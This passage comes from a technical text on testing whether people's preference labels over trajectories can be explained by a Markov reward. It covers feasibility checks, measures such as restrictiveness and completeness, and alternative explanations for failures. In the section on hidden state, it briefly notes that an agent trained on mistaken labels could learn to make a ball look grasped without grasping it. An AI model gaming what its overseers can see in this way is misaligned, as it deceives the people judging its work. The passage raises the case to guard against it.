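All of this assumes that d stays fixed as comparisons accumulate, but in many data sets d grows with them. Suppose every trajectory contains a state-action pair that occurs in no other trajectory. If the labels contain no cycle, we can number the trajectories from least to most preferred, set all other rewards to zero, and choose the reward of each trajectory's unique pair so that its return equals its number. This Markov reward fits every comparison, even if the labeler's preferences don't follow any Markov reward.

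Random segments from continuous control are normally like this, because they almost never share a state. If each segment also appears in only one comparison, the comparisons can't form a cycle. Each comparison then adds a dimension, so N never exceeds d. Even ten thousand such comparisons always pass, whereas two well-chosen comparisons in the running example fail half the time if their labels are coin tosses.

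We can check for this problem before anyone labels the comparisons. Let T be the number of trajectories and c the number of separate groups they form when we connect the two trajectories in each comparison. Under an arbitrary trajectory utility, T − c of the differences between compared trajectories can vary independently. Under a Markov reward, d can. If d = T − c, a Markov reward can reproduce the differences of any utility, so every cycle-free set of labels passes. If d is smaller, at least one cycle-free set fails. The gap T − c − d is the number of independent restrictions that the Markov hypothesis adds.

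| Comparisons | T − c | d | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs of segments that share no states | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 12 with 11, and 22 with 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All six pairs of the running example | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All pairs from three openings and three continuations | 8 | 4 | 4 |

A gap of zero is just as bad for the likelihood ratio test of additivity, which then has no degrees of freedom.

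When the gap is positive but small, it helps to know which comparisons are responsible. A certificate of infeasibility must make the difference vectors cancel. So if a state-action pair has a nonzero entry in only one difference vector, that comparison can't be part of any certificate, and we can remove it. This may leave another state-action pair with only one nonzero entry, so we repeat the step until nothing changes. Only the comparisons that remain can contribute to a failure, and in a data set of 5,000 there may be only a few dozen.

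### Limits on the reward that restore a test

When states are continuous, the test is meaningful only if we restrict the reward, and a failure then rules out only rewards of that kind. If the reward is a weighted sum of 12 features of the current state and action, the comparisons span at most 12 dimensions, however many segments we collect. Cover's formula is also more accurate here than for visit counts, because sums of speeds or distances are usually in general position. With 24 comparisons, labels chosen by coin toss have an even chance of failing the test.

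We can also require the reward to be smooth, meaning that the rewards of two state-action pairs differ by at most L times the distance between them. These constraints are linear inequalities, so the check remains a linear program. If L is zero, all rewards are equal, and if L is large enough, any labels without a cycle pass, so a fixed L chosen for convenience could make the check pass or fail. It is better to find the smallest L that satisfies every comparison with a margin of 1, then do the same for many sets of random labels on the same trajectory pairs. If the labeler's answers require as large an L as random labels do, smooth Markov rewards fit them no better than they fit random labels.

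### Comparisons that can fail

The most efficient design is a closed set of four trajectories, in which the same two continuations follow each of two openings. This is the swap test applied to openings, and the running example is one such set. With coin-toss labels, the two comparisons contradict each other half the time. Five sets with no parts in common use ten comparisons, and coin-toss labels pass all five sets just 3% of the time. Ten comparisons in general position in the same five or more dimensions would pass far more often, and in ten dimensions they would always pass.

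Comparing all six pairs in each set mainly helps to check for cycles. Extra labels are better used to add openings and continuations. With m openings and n continuations, a trajectory utility has mn − 1 free differences and a Markov reward has m + n − 2, so the Markov reward imposes (m − 1)(n − 1) restrictions. Five of each give 25 trajectories and 16 restrictions. In continuous control, two openings rarely end in the same state by accident, but an experimenter can arrange it, for instance by having a robot arm return to a rest position between the opening and the continuation.

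The direct form of the common-first-step test, which adds one step to both trajectories, also fails half the time with coin-toss labels.

Repeated comparisons are still necessary for estimating the error rate, but they shouldn't count toward the chance of failing, because a design with only repeats fails the plain check very often without ever testing the Markov hypothesis.

### Questions that identify a reward may not test it

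The minimum numbers of comparisons given earlier, from Drago and colleagues, are for finding all the rewards compatible with someone's preferences. They arise because a learner must at least know how the labeler ranks the SA state-action pairs at each of the H steps. If the learner has to choose all its questions beforehand, any two state-action pairs it doesn't compare might be neighbors in the ranking, so it has to compare every two. If it can use earlier answers to choose later questions, ranking the state-action pairs is an ordinary sorting problem.

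Drago and colleagues prove that, with noise-free labels, removing a single comparison from a minimal set can in the worst case leave an error as large as the whole range of possible rewards. This happens because, in some environment, the missing comparison is the only evidence about which of two trajectories is better.

Even this thorough set of questions doesn't test whether a Markov reward exists. For each question, the algorithm takes the same background trajectory, replaces the state-action pair at a single step in two different ways, and asks the labeler to compare the results. With ten states, four actions and twenty steps, this involves 781 trajectories, all connected, so T − c is 780. The number of dimensions is also 780, so the gap is zero. If the labeler answers all 15,600 questions without a cycle, a Markov reward will fit the answers, even if the labeler's preferences depend heavily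 on history.

A tester has to ask the same question against a second background. Drago and colleagues call two questions equivalent if they have the same difference vector, since both carry the same information about a Markov reward. In the running example, comparing 12 with 11 is equivalent to comparing 22 with 21. A learner that trusts the Markov assumption therefore has no reason to ask both, but asking the second question is how a tester checks that assumption. A tester who knows where to look needs far fewer questions to find a violation than to identify a reward, but being sure that no violation exists would require every trajectory to appear in some comparison.

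Drago and colleagues also assume that a learner can construct any trajectory. In a real environment, replacing one state in the middle of a recorded trajectory usually produces a sequence that couldn't have happened.

### How often would the model have fitted anything?

Economists face the same problem when they test whether people's choices fit a theory. In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, Selten takes the hit rate, which is the share of observed outcomes that the theory predicts correctly, and subtracts the area, which is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. For trajectory comparisons, the hit rate can be the share of labelers whose answers pass the check, and the area can be the share of random label sets that pass. If 70% of labelers and 50% of random label sets pass, the measure is 0.2. If 70% of labelers pass on all six comparisons of the running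 example, where only 12.5% of random label sets pass, the measure is 0.575.

Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, shows how to put confidence intervals on this measure, with an example that resembles the choice between Markov and history-dependent rewards. The data are the purchases of 671 Spanish households over eight quarters. One model adds up a utility for each quarter, with no memory. Two others let past tobacco consumption affect current utility, either from the previous quarter only or as a stock that builds up and wears off. A fourth requires only that each quarter's purchases maximize one fixed utility within that quarter's spending. Demuynck estimated the area with 1,000 random data sets per household, and the published results imply these shares:

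| Model | Households that fit | Random data that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over quarters, no memory | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| Memory of the previous quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Memory as a stock | 53% | 38% |
| Each quarter separately | 92% | 91% |

Random purchases fit the fourth model almost as often as real ones do, so its good fit is weak evidence for it. Adding memory of one quarter raises the number of households that fit from 1 to about 174, but nearly all of that increase occurs because the model is more permissive. Only the model with a stock has a 95% confidence interval clearly above zero. The intervals rely on large samples. In simulations with ten data sets, a nominal 5% test wrongly rejected 18% of the time, so the method is unreliable for a handful of labelers.

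Selten's measure counts only exact fits. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, object that this treats very different models alike. In their example with two outcomes between 0 and 1, one model requires the second outcome to be higher than the first. Another divides the square of possible outcomes into a fine checkerboard and allows only the black squares. Each model allows half of all outcomes, but every outcome is close to one the checkerboard allows, so the checkerboard excludes almost nothing of interest. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, notes a related failure. If a model has a few adjustable parameters, its exact predictions have zero volume among all possible outcomes, so its area is zero however flexible it is. This happens with an additive Bradley-Terry model if we judge it by choice probabilities instead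 of labels.

Fudenberg and colleagues propose a measure called restrictiveness. They generate many artificial data sets that satisfy some background conditions, fit the model to each, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model fits every data set exactly, and 1 means it does no better than the baseline. The first model above scores about 0.30 and the checkerboard about 0.02.

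For a Markov reward, it is sensible to require as a background condition that the labels contain no cycle, since a cycle isn't evidence about history. The error can be the share of labels that the best Markov reward gets wrong, and the baseline can be a coin toss, which gets half wrong. All six pairs in the running example allow 24 possible rankings. A Markov reward fits 8 of them exactly, gets one label wrong in another 8, and gets two wrong in the rest. It therefore gets one label in six wrong on average, compared with three for the baseline, so the restrictiveness is 1/3. Comparing only 12 with 11 and 22 with 21 raises the restrictiveness to 1/2, and for segments that share no states it is 0.

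Counting parameters is a poor substitute for this calculation, because a model with few parameters can still be flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory, a model of choice under risk, captured 95% of the predictable variation in a dataset of people's lottery valuations. But *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) puts the restrictiveness of a three-parameter version on such lotteries at only 0.28.

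Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, connect restrictiveness to Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in machine learning theory. Rademacher complexity is the average, over random labels of +1 and −1, of the highest correlation a model can achieve with the labels. Ellis and Neff prove that if the artificial data are such random labels and the error is one minus the correlation, Rademacher complexity equals one minus the model's average error. With a coin-toss baseline, this is also one minus the model's restrictiveness. For the two comparisons in the running example, the best Markov reward gets both random labels right half the time, for a correlation of 1, and one of them right otherwise, for a correlation of 0, so the complexity is 1/2.

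The connection is useful because Rademacher complexity bounds how much worse a fitted model can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. It also shows a weakness of coin-toss labels. As the number of comparisons grows, the complexity of any model that can't fit every pattern tends to zero. A Markov reward and a reward with a little memory then both appear fully restrictive, although the second allows more behavior. Ellis and Neff recommend artificial data with more structure. The artificial labels should come from history-dependent rewards if the goal is to find out whether a test can separate those rewards from Markov ones.

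This choice can't be automatic. In an earlier version of their paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) suggest trying several options and compare the choice to picking the alternatives for a power calculation, which also depends on judgment and prior knowledge.

When the reward model is a neural network, we can't list every set of labels it could fit, but we can train it on artificial labels and measure how well it fits them. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) uses this approach to extend restrictiveness to whole prediction procedures at a given sample size, without a description of the model class. If a reward network of the usual size ranks 98% of randomly labeled pairs correctly, then ranking 98% of a person's labeled pairs correctly is not impressive.

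### A simulation for the actual set of questions

The formulas above are good for planning, but real sets of comparisons have repeats, shared parts and uneven coverage. A simulation takes all of this into account:

1. **Fix the questions.** Use the actual list of pairs, with the actual number of labels for each. If earlier answers determined later questions, simulate that selection as well.
2. **Simulate random labels.** Toss a coin for every label, and separately label the pairs according to random rankings of the trajectories, which excludes cycles. The share that passes the check is the area in Selten's measure.
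3. **Simulate a Markov labeler with noise.** Draw a reward, label the pairs by their returns, and add errors at the rate estimated from repeated comparisons. Choose the cutoff of the test so that it rejects at most 5% of these data sets.
4. **Simulate a history-dependent labeler with the same noise.** Add a term that depends on earlier steps, such as a bonus for choosing a different action from last time. The share of data sets that the test now rejects is its power.

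A thousand simulated data sets of each kind are enough to estimate any of these shares with a standard error below 2 percentage points.

Take ten comparisons with one label each and an error rate of 10%. In one design they are ten pairs of unrelated segments, and in the other they are five closed sets. A Markov labeler's two answers in a closed set contradict each other 18% of the time, as calculated earlier, so the plain check would reject 63% of such labelers. Suppose we reject only if at least three of the five sets contain a contradiction. This case is simple enough to calculate exactly:

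| Labeler | Unrelated segments: rejected | Five closed sets: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0% | 50% |
| Markov reward | 0% | 4% |
| History reverses the preference in one set | 0% | 13% |
| History reverses the preference in all five | 0% | 96% |

Ten labels can give an excellent test or no test at all, depending on which comparisons are chosen. Even the good design is weak when history matters in only one of the sets. In that case, it would be better to collect more labels on a set where history seems likely to matter. The result is also sensitive to the error rate. At a 20% error rate, the same rule rejects 19% of Markov labelers, so it is safer to run the simulation with an error rate at the upper end of the plausible range.

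On a single comparison set, the test rejects a labeler who presses keys at random more often than one whose preferences depend on history. The tester should therefore check that the labeler's repeated answers agree more often than they would by chance before taking a rejection as evidence that preferences depend on history.

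## Measuring how far preferences are from a Markov reward

With enough labels, a test can reject a Markov reward because of a difference too small to matter. Suppose a labeler chooses 12 over 11 in 72% of showings and 22 over 21 in 70%. With about 8,000 labels per pair, the equality test has 80% power to detect this difference. Yet the labeler usually favors action 2 in s₁ in both pairs, so a Markov reward can rank both correctly.

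A reversed preference may not change which behavior is best. Suppose a labeler ranks the four trajectories, from best to worst, as 12, 21, 22, 11. This ranking contains the exchange violation of the running example, so no Markov reward produces it. But a reward that favors action 1 in s₀ and action 2 in s₁ still leads an agent to 12, the labeler's first choice. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much an agent could lose by using a Markov reward, or how well such a reward predicts the labeler's choices.

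### The closest Markov reward

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, measure the misfit with a quadratic program, which minimizes a sum of squares subject to linear constraints. It takes a complete ranking of the trajectories and chooses two things together: a trajectory utility u that respects the ranking, and a Markov reward whose returns G come as close to u as possible. The reward may depend on the time step. The program is to

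minimize the sum over all trajectories of (u(τ) − G(τ))²
subject to u = 1 for the best trajectory, u = 0 for the worst, and a gap of at least ε between neighbors in the ranking.

η* is the smallest possible sum. The first two constraints fix the scale, since otherwise shrinking all the utilities would shrink the sum. The user chooses a small positive gap ε, which prevents the program from turning strict preferences into ties.

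For fixed utilities, finding the rewards is an ordinary least-squares problem. The paper's formula inverts a matrix that has no inverse if there are two or more steps, because adding 1 to every reward at one step and subtracting 1 from every reward at another leaves every return unchanged. A pseudo-inverse or a standard least-squares routine avoids this.

For the ranking 12, 21, 22, 11, we can find η* by hand. Under any Markov reward, G(12) + G(21) = G(11) + G(22). The utilities violate this equation by

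u(12) + u(21) − u(11) − u(22) = 1 + u(21) − u(22),

which is at least 1 + ε. The least-squares fit spreads the violation evenly over the four trajectories, so each return is off by (1 + ε)/4, and η* = 4 · ((1 + ε)/4)² = (1 + ε)²/4. With ε = 0.1, η* is about 0.30.

### How η* depends on the gap

Drago and colleagues state that η* is zero if a Markov reward can represent the preferences and positive otherwise. This is correct only if ε is small enough. Take the course with gates described earlier, with three gates and this ranking of the tokens collected:

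123, 12, 13, 23, 1, 2, 3, none.

Token values of 4, 3 and 2 produce the ranking, with totals of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. If we rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1, the smallest gap is 1/9, and no other token values give a larger one. But the program accepts any ε up to 1/7. At ε = 1/7, the eight utilities must be evenly spaced, and η* is about 0.01 even though a Markov reward fits the ranking. The reward the program returns also ranks all eight trajectories correctly.

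A very small ε causes the opposite problem. The ranking 12, 11, 21, 22 contains the same exchange violation as before, but the program can now set u(11) = 1 − ε and u(21) = ε, which reduces the violation of the equation to 2ε and gives η* = ε². With ε = 0.001, η* is one millionth, which a solver may not distinguish from zero. The feasibility check is therefore better for testing whether a Markov reward fits. Values of η* are comparable between two rankings only if both have the same number of trajectories and the same ε.

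### What the approximation can cost

Theorem 6.1 connects η* to the agent's behavior. For a complete ranking, it implies that a policy that is optimal for the approximating reward has an expected utility within

2√η*

of the best that any policy can achieve, including policies that use the whole history. The proof is short. Replacing u with G changes the expected utility of any policy by at most the largest error on a single trajectory. This can make the best policy look worse and another policy look better, so the total loss is at most twice the largest error. The largest error, in turn, is at most √η*.

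In the first example, the theorem's bound on the loss is 2√η* = 1 + ε, which is uninformative because utilities run from 0 to 1 and no policy can lose more than 1. The intermediate step of the proof gives a better bound. The largest error is (1 + ε)/4, so the loss is at most (1 + ε)/2, or 0.55 when ε = 0.1.

The actual loss can come close to this, depending on a choice that the program leaves open. Only the gap between u(21) and u(22) affects η*, so the solver may place the two trajectories anywhere between the best and the worst:

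| | 12 | 21 | 22 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution: utility | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| First solution: return | 0.725 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| Second solution: utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second solution: return | 0.725 | 0.325 | 0.775 | 0.275 |

Both solutions have the same η*, but an agent trained on the first reward chooses 12 and loses nothing, while one trained on the second chooses 22 and loses 0.5.

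The theorem's bound is below 1 only if η* is below 0.25, and it guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 only if η* is at most 0.000625. These thresholds are harder to meet with more trajectories, because η* is the sum of their squared errors. With 10,000 trajectories and a typical error of 0.005, η* is 0.25 and the bound is 1. The bound based on the largest error doesn't grow in this way. We can also minimize the largest error directly, which turns the quadratic program into a linear one.

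A small bound can still be misleading, because it limits the loss as measured by the utilities the program chose. A ranking shows which trajectory is better but not by how much, and the program picks the utilities that a Markov reward can match most closely. For the ranking 12, 11, 21, 22 with ε = 0.01, it sets u(11) to 0.99, and the theorem limits the loss to 0.02. The approximating reward gives 12 and 11 the same return, so an agent may choose 11. If the labeler values 12 at 1 and 11 at 0.6, that choice loses 0.4, twenty times the bound.

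The bound is therefore most useful when we know something about the sizes of the differences, for example from lottery questions. The theorem holds for any two utilities that are close enough, so we can fix u at the estimated values and fit only the reward. Without such information, we can still compare some policies. Drago and colleagues prove that one policy is at least as good as another under every utility consistent with the ranking if and only if, for each n, it is at least as likely to produce one of the n best trajectories. Often neither policy passes this test. In one example with three trajectories, the first policy produces the best half the time and the middle one half the time, while the second produces the best 80% of the time and the worst 20%. The second policy is better if the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, but the first is better if the worst trajectory has a utility of −2 instead.

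The program also requires the labeler's true ranking of every trajectory, which is practical only for small tasks. We can run it on only the trajectories that people compared, but the bound then covers only policies that produce those trajectories. If the labeler finds some trajectories incomparable, Drago and colleagues use m utilities instead of one, and the bound becomes 2√(mη*). They leave sampling noise and incomplete comparisons to future work, so η* has no confidence interval, and a wrong label counts as a real preference.

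### Completeness

We can measure predictive misfit directly from noisy labels, without knowing the labeler's utilities. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the completeness of a model as

(baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The best achievable error is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction for each question. A completeness of 0% means the model predicts no better than the baseline, and 100% means no model using the same information could predict better.

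Fudenberg and colleagues show why error rates alone can mislead. They used a model of strategic thinking to predict people's moves in two sets of games with three possible actions. The model's completeness was almost the same on both sets, at 68% and 67%, although it was wrong 49% of the time on the first and 44% on the second. The best achievable error was also lower on the second set, at 34% rather than 41%, so the model's lower error there doesn't show that it suits those games better.

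For trajectory comparisons, suppose two labelers each compare 12 with 11 thirty times and 21 with 22 ten times. The first prefers action 2 in s₁ whatever came before, but chooses it only 70% of the time. The second wants the two actions to differ and has an error rate of 10%. For both labelers, the best Markov reward favors action 2 in s₁. On average it contradicts 12 of the first labeler's 40 labels, and also 12 of the second's: 3 slips on the first pair and 9 correct answers on the second. The expected results are:

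| | First labeler | Second labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to remove before a Markov reward fits | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the Markov reward on new labels | 70% | 70% |
| Best achievable accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Completeness of the Markov reward | 100% | 50% |

Completeness distinguishes the two labelers because repeated labels show that the second is much more predictable than we would expect from the Markov reward. The share of removed labels and the accuracy on new labels don't distinguish them, since both measures count slips and real violations in the same way.

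### Estimating the best achievable accuracy

If a labeler judges the same pair many times, the best prediction is the answer they give most often. A simple estimate of the best achievable accuracy is therefore the share of each pair's labels that match its majority answer, averaged over pairs. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes the equivalent estimate for classification errors.

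With few labels per pair, this estimate is too high, because each label counts toward the majority it is compared with. If every label is a coin toss and each pair has five, an average of 69% agree with the majority, although nobody can predict more than 50% of the labels on average. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this bias is at most q(1 − q)/(m|2q − 1|) for a pair with m labels and a choice probability of q. With five labels, that is about 2 percentage points at q = 0.9, but the bound is very loose near q = 0.5, where the bias can shrink as slowly as 1/√m.

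The bias affects published ceilings on accuracy. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers judged each pair of AI-generated designs, uses the majority share as its ceiling and reports 74.1%, only about 5 points above what coin tosses would give. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with fifteen listeners for each pair of synthetic speech clips. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of individual listeners agreed with it. But when the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed 53% of the time.

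We can avoid counting labels twice by finding the majority from half of the labels and measuring agreement on the other half. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) recommends this kind of split. Splitting the labels tends to make the estimate too low, because the majority in a small sample may not match the labeler's more frequent choice. For a labeler who chooses one trajectory 70% of the time, the split method gives an average estimate of 63% with five labels in each half, while the simple method gives 75% with five labels in total. Reporting both estimates shows roughly where the true value lies.

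If we measure squared error instead of accuracy, two independent labels per pair are enough for an unbiased estimate of the best achievable error. The model predicts a probability f that the labeler prefers the first trajectory, and its error is (1 − f)² if the labeler does and f² otherwise. Always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25. The best prediction is the true probability p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). Two independent labels conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), so the best achievable error is half the expected conflict rate.

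In the example, repeated labels conflict 42% of the time for the first labeler and 18% for the second, so the lowest achievable squared errors are 0.21 and 0.09. For both labelers, a Bradley-Terry fit predicts a 70% preference for action 2 in s₁ and has an error of 0.21. Completeness is 100% for the first labeler and (0.25 − 0.21)/(0.25 − 0.09) = 25% for the second. The 25% is lower than the earlier 50% because squared error also penalizes predicting 70% when the true probability is 90%. A report should therefore specify which error it uses.

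People must give the repeated labels under the same conditions as the labels we want to predict. Ushio and colleagues describe an image dataset in which people made the repeated judgments from shrunken images, which made the task harder. The estimated best achievable error was larger than the error of an existing neural network.

### Interpreting a completeness score

Completeness depends on how often we ask about each pair. If the second labeler judges the two pairs equally often, a Markov reward is right half the time, and its completeness is 0%. If 90% of the comparisons are between 12 and 11, it is 80%. Einsiedler proves that the completeness of a given prediction rule is a weighted average of its completeness in each situation. Each situation's weight is its frequency times how much the best prediction improves on the baseline there, so pairs on which the labeler chooses each trajectory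 half the time have no weight. For the second labeler, the Markov reward scores 100% on the first pair and −100% on the second, where it does worse than guessing. Listing the scores by pair shows which pairs the reward fails to fit.

Low completeness can also come from cyclic preferences or a wrong link function, rather than from history dependence. To separate these causes, we can fit a score for each whole trajectory to the same labels, as in the additivity test. Suppose the Markov reward has a completeness of 60%. If the trajectory scores reach 95%, most of the gap comes from the assumption that rewards add up along the trajectory. If they reach only 65%, most of the gap has other causes, and a history-dependent reward with the same link function would help little.

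We should report completeness together with restrictiveness, the measure described earlier of how much a model rules out. But these two measures may not be enough to choose a model, because a more flexible model is usually more complete and less restrictive. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) combines fit and flexibility into one score. A model's score on a data set is the highest probability the model can give that data set, divided by the sum of the highest probabilities it can give each possible data set. A more flexible model has a larger sum, so it needs a better fit to get the same score.

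Suppose we have one label for 12 against 11 and one for 22 against 21. An additive Bradley-Terry model can give a probability of up to 1 to each of the two label sets that favor the same action in s₁, and up to ¼ to each of the two contradictory sets. Dividing these maximum probabilities by their sum, 2.5, gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1. An unrestricted trajectory utility can fit any of the four sets perfectly, so each gets a score of 0.25. If the labels agree, the Markov reward scores higher by a factor of 1.6, and if they contradict each other, the unrestricted utility scores higher by a factor of 2.5. With only two labels, neither result is strong evidence.

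## When a failed test justifies a history-dependent reward

When a test rejects the Markov hypothesis, the labeler's preferences may depend on history, but several other causes can produce the same labels. Each has a different fix, such as a separate reward for each person or an extra variable in the state, and most of these fixes are simpler than a reward with memory.

### Several labelers in one data set

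Suppose two people label the running example. One always prefers action 2 in s₁ and labels every comparison of 12 with 11. The other always prefers action 1 in s₁ and labels every comparison of 21 with 22. The combined labels are 12 over 11 and 21 over 22, which is an exchange violation, even though a Markov reward fits each person's labels perfectly.

Assigning pairs to people at random prevents this, apart from chance, because these two choices can't both win a majority in the same group of Markov labelers. Longer violations can arise even when everyone judges every pair. Take one state with actions a, b, c and d, and three people who add up rewards without discounting. The first values only c, the second values a and d equally and nothing else, and the third values only b:

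| Comparison | Values c | Values a and d | Values b | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac or bb | ac | ac | bb | ac |
| cb or ad | cb | ad | cb | cb |
| bd or cc | cc | bd | bd | bd |

The majority choices are the three comparisons from Slinko's earlier example, with bc changed to cb, so no Markov reward fits them, even one that depends on the time step. Majorities can also form a cycle if three people each hold a different one of the three rankings, as in the voting paradox described earlier.

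We can test each person's labels separately to see whether a failure comes from pooling people with different preferences or from history-dependent preferences, but a small set of labels can easily pass. If each person has time for only a few questions, we can ask everyone to compare the same two pairs, 12 with 11 and 21 with 22, and count the people who favor a different action in s₁ each time. With an error rate of 10%, a Markov labeler does this 18% of the time, whichever action they prefer. We would therefore expect about 7 out of 40 Markov labelers to do it, even if half of them prefer each action. If instead half of the 40 people want the two actions in a trajectory to differ and half want them to match, we would expect about 33. The pooled choices split evenly on both pairs in either case, so we need each person's pair of answers to tell the two groups apart.

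If the test failed because comparisons from different people were pooled, each person or group needs its own Markov reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses standard Markov networks to learn rewards for users with diverse preferences. Its labels came from scripts that scored nonlinear features of whole segments, and noise altered 16% or 28% of them. Because no people gave labels, the experiments don't show how well the method works for people.

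### A state that omits something, or a labeler who can't see it

Suppose action 1 in s₀ leaves a door open and action 2 shuts it. In s₁, action 2 drives forward and action 1 waits. A labeler who wants the robot to drive only through open doors will prefer 12 to 11 and 21 to 22. The labeler can see the door in every frame, but the state doesn't record whether it is open, so these preferences look as if they depend on the first action.

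In a simulator, we can test this by changing only the door. After the robot takes action 2 in s₀, we reopen the door and ask the labeler to compare driving with waiting. If they now prefer driving, the door explains the violation, and adding it to the state fixes the reward. If they still prefer waiting, the first action itself seems to matter.

Someone first has to identify the door as the missing variable. We can watch the certificate's recordings side by side and look for differences between moments assigned the same state. We can also ask the labelers for their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people record reasons along with each preference, and the reward model learns to predict both. The reasons are meant to guide the reward model, but one such as "the door was shut" would also point a tester to the missing variable.

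The labeler may also see less than the state contains. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behavior. In Lang and Forré's model, a trajectory has each feature to some degree, and the person's values assign a weight to each feature. The feedback is the weighted sum of the features the person believes are present, which may differ from the actual ones.

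People with a limited view still satisfy the Markov hypothesis if they judge each frame only by what is visible in it and the state determines what is visible, because their judgment is then a function of the current state and action. The hypothesis can fail when they use memory to fill in what they can't see. Suppose the arm hides the ball in s₁, and the labeler infers from the first action whether the hand is holding it. Their preference in s₁ then depends on the first action, even if they care only about where the ball is now.

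To check whether the contradictions come from something labelers couldn't see, we can show them the same pairs with a second camera angle or a caption that states the hidden fact. If the contradictions disappear, we should collect new labels with the added information. A history-dependent reward fitted to the old labels would reproduce the labelers' wrong guesses along with the right ones, and an agent could learn to make the ball look grasped without grasping it.

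### Regret and endings

People may also judge a segment by something other than the rewards collected in it, such as regret, the loss compared with the best possible behavior. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2. But each step away leaves the agent two steps farther from the goal than a step toward it would have, so the regrets are 0 and 4, respectively.

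Regret adds up over steps, so in a task without a time limit, some Markov reward fits comparisons based on regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes they judge by return. The algorithm can still fit the labels, but the "reward" it learns is the optimal advantage of each action, which is the negative of that action's regret.

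Regret can therefore explain a failed check only when the check restricts the reward in some further way. For example, the check may use only a few features. If they count only coins, roadblocks and types of road, two drives with equal counts have a difference vector of zero, even if one approaches the destination and the other moves away. The check then fails if a labeler prefers the one that approaches. The check to run next uses a separate reward for each location and move. If the drives have a time limit, the loss from a detour also depends on how much time remains, so the check needs a stage-dependent reward.

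People who judge a segment by where it ends produce a different pattern of preferences. Suppose one segment shows a robot going from its charger to a far corner and back, and another shows it going from the corner to the charger and back. Both contain the same two moves, so any strict preference between them rules out a stationary, undiscounted reward. Someone who wants the robot to end up at its charger will prefer the first segment, even if they don't care about history. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models these judgments with a "bootstrapped return", the sum of the rewards in the segment plus a value for its last state. *SP3O* (2026) also allows for people who judge by the value of the last state and action, and proposes a choice model between return and regret.

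We can test for this by adding one column per state to the linear program. The entry is 1 if only the preferred segment ends in that state, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. If the program becomes feasible, a Markov reward plus a value for the final state explains the labels. We can also compare only segments that start in the same state. With deterministic transitions, the value of the final state then equals the value of the shared starting state plus the changes in value at each step. Each change depends only on the current state and action, so a Markov reward can include it.

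Comparisons of complete trajectories are the easiest to interpret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the regret model makes the same predictions as the return model when transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The running example meets these conditions, so neither regret nor the trajectories' endings can explain its violation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* asks people to compare whole trajectories instead of segments to reduce errors from a wrong choice model.

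A tester can also change the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people learned the rewards of a delivery game and then compared segments under different conditions. Showing them each segment's return or regret significantly shifted their choices toward that quantity, in groups of about 40. Training people to compute either quantity did the same in groups of 10. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly but significantly toward return in groups of 9. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game.

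Everyone in that game had learned the same rewards, so the differences came from how people turned rewards into answers. If a violation disappears when the question is reworded, it probably has a similar origin. But a tester shouldn't train labelers to add up rewards before a Markov test, because labelers who follow that training will pass even if their own preferences depend on history.

### Discounts, clocks and presentation order

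If the discount is wrong or the reward should depend on time, the winners and losers in a certificate match in their total visits but not at each time step. Rerunning the program with other discounts, or with a separate reward for each time step, shows whether either is the cause. A labeler who gives more weight to the end of a clip behaves as if the discount were above 1. If the clips are of equal length, a separate reward for each time step can also fit this behavior.

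A reward that seems to depend on history may depend only on the current state and elapsed time. This is true of the Timer task described earlier and of another task from Early and colleagues, Moving, in which the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed. In their Charger task, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. Adding elapsed time to the state isn't enough to capture this, but adding a single variable for the current charge is.

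Where clips appear on the screen can also create false violations. Suppose a labeler has no preference among the trajectories in the running example but picks the clip on the left 70% of the time. If 12 and 21 are always on the left, the labeler will choose each of them 70% of the time, and about 49 labels per pair will usually be enough to wrongly reject a Markov reward. Showing each trajectory equally often on each side brings both shares back to 50%.

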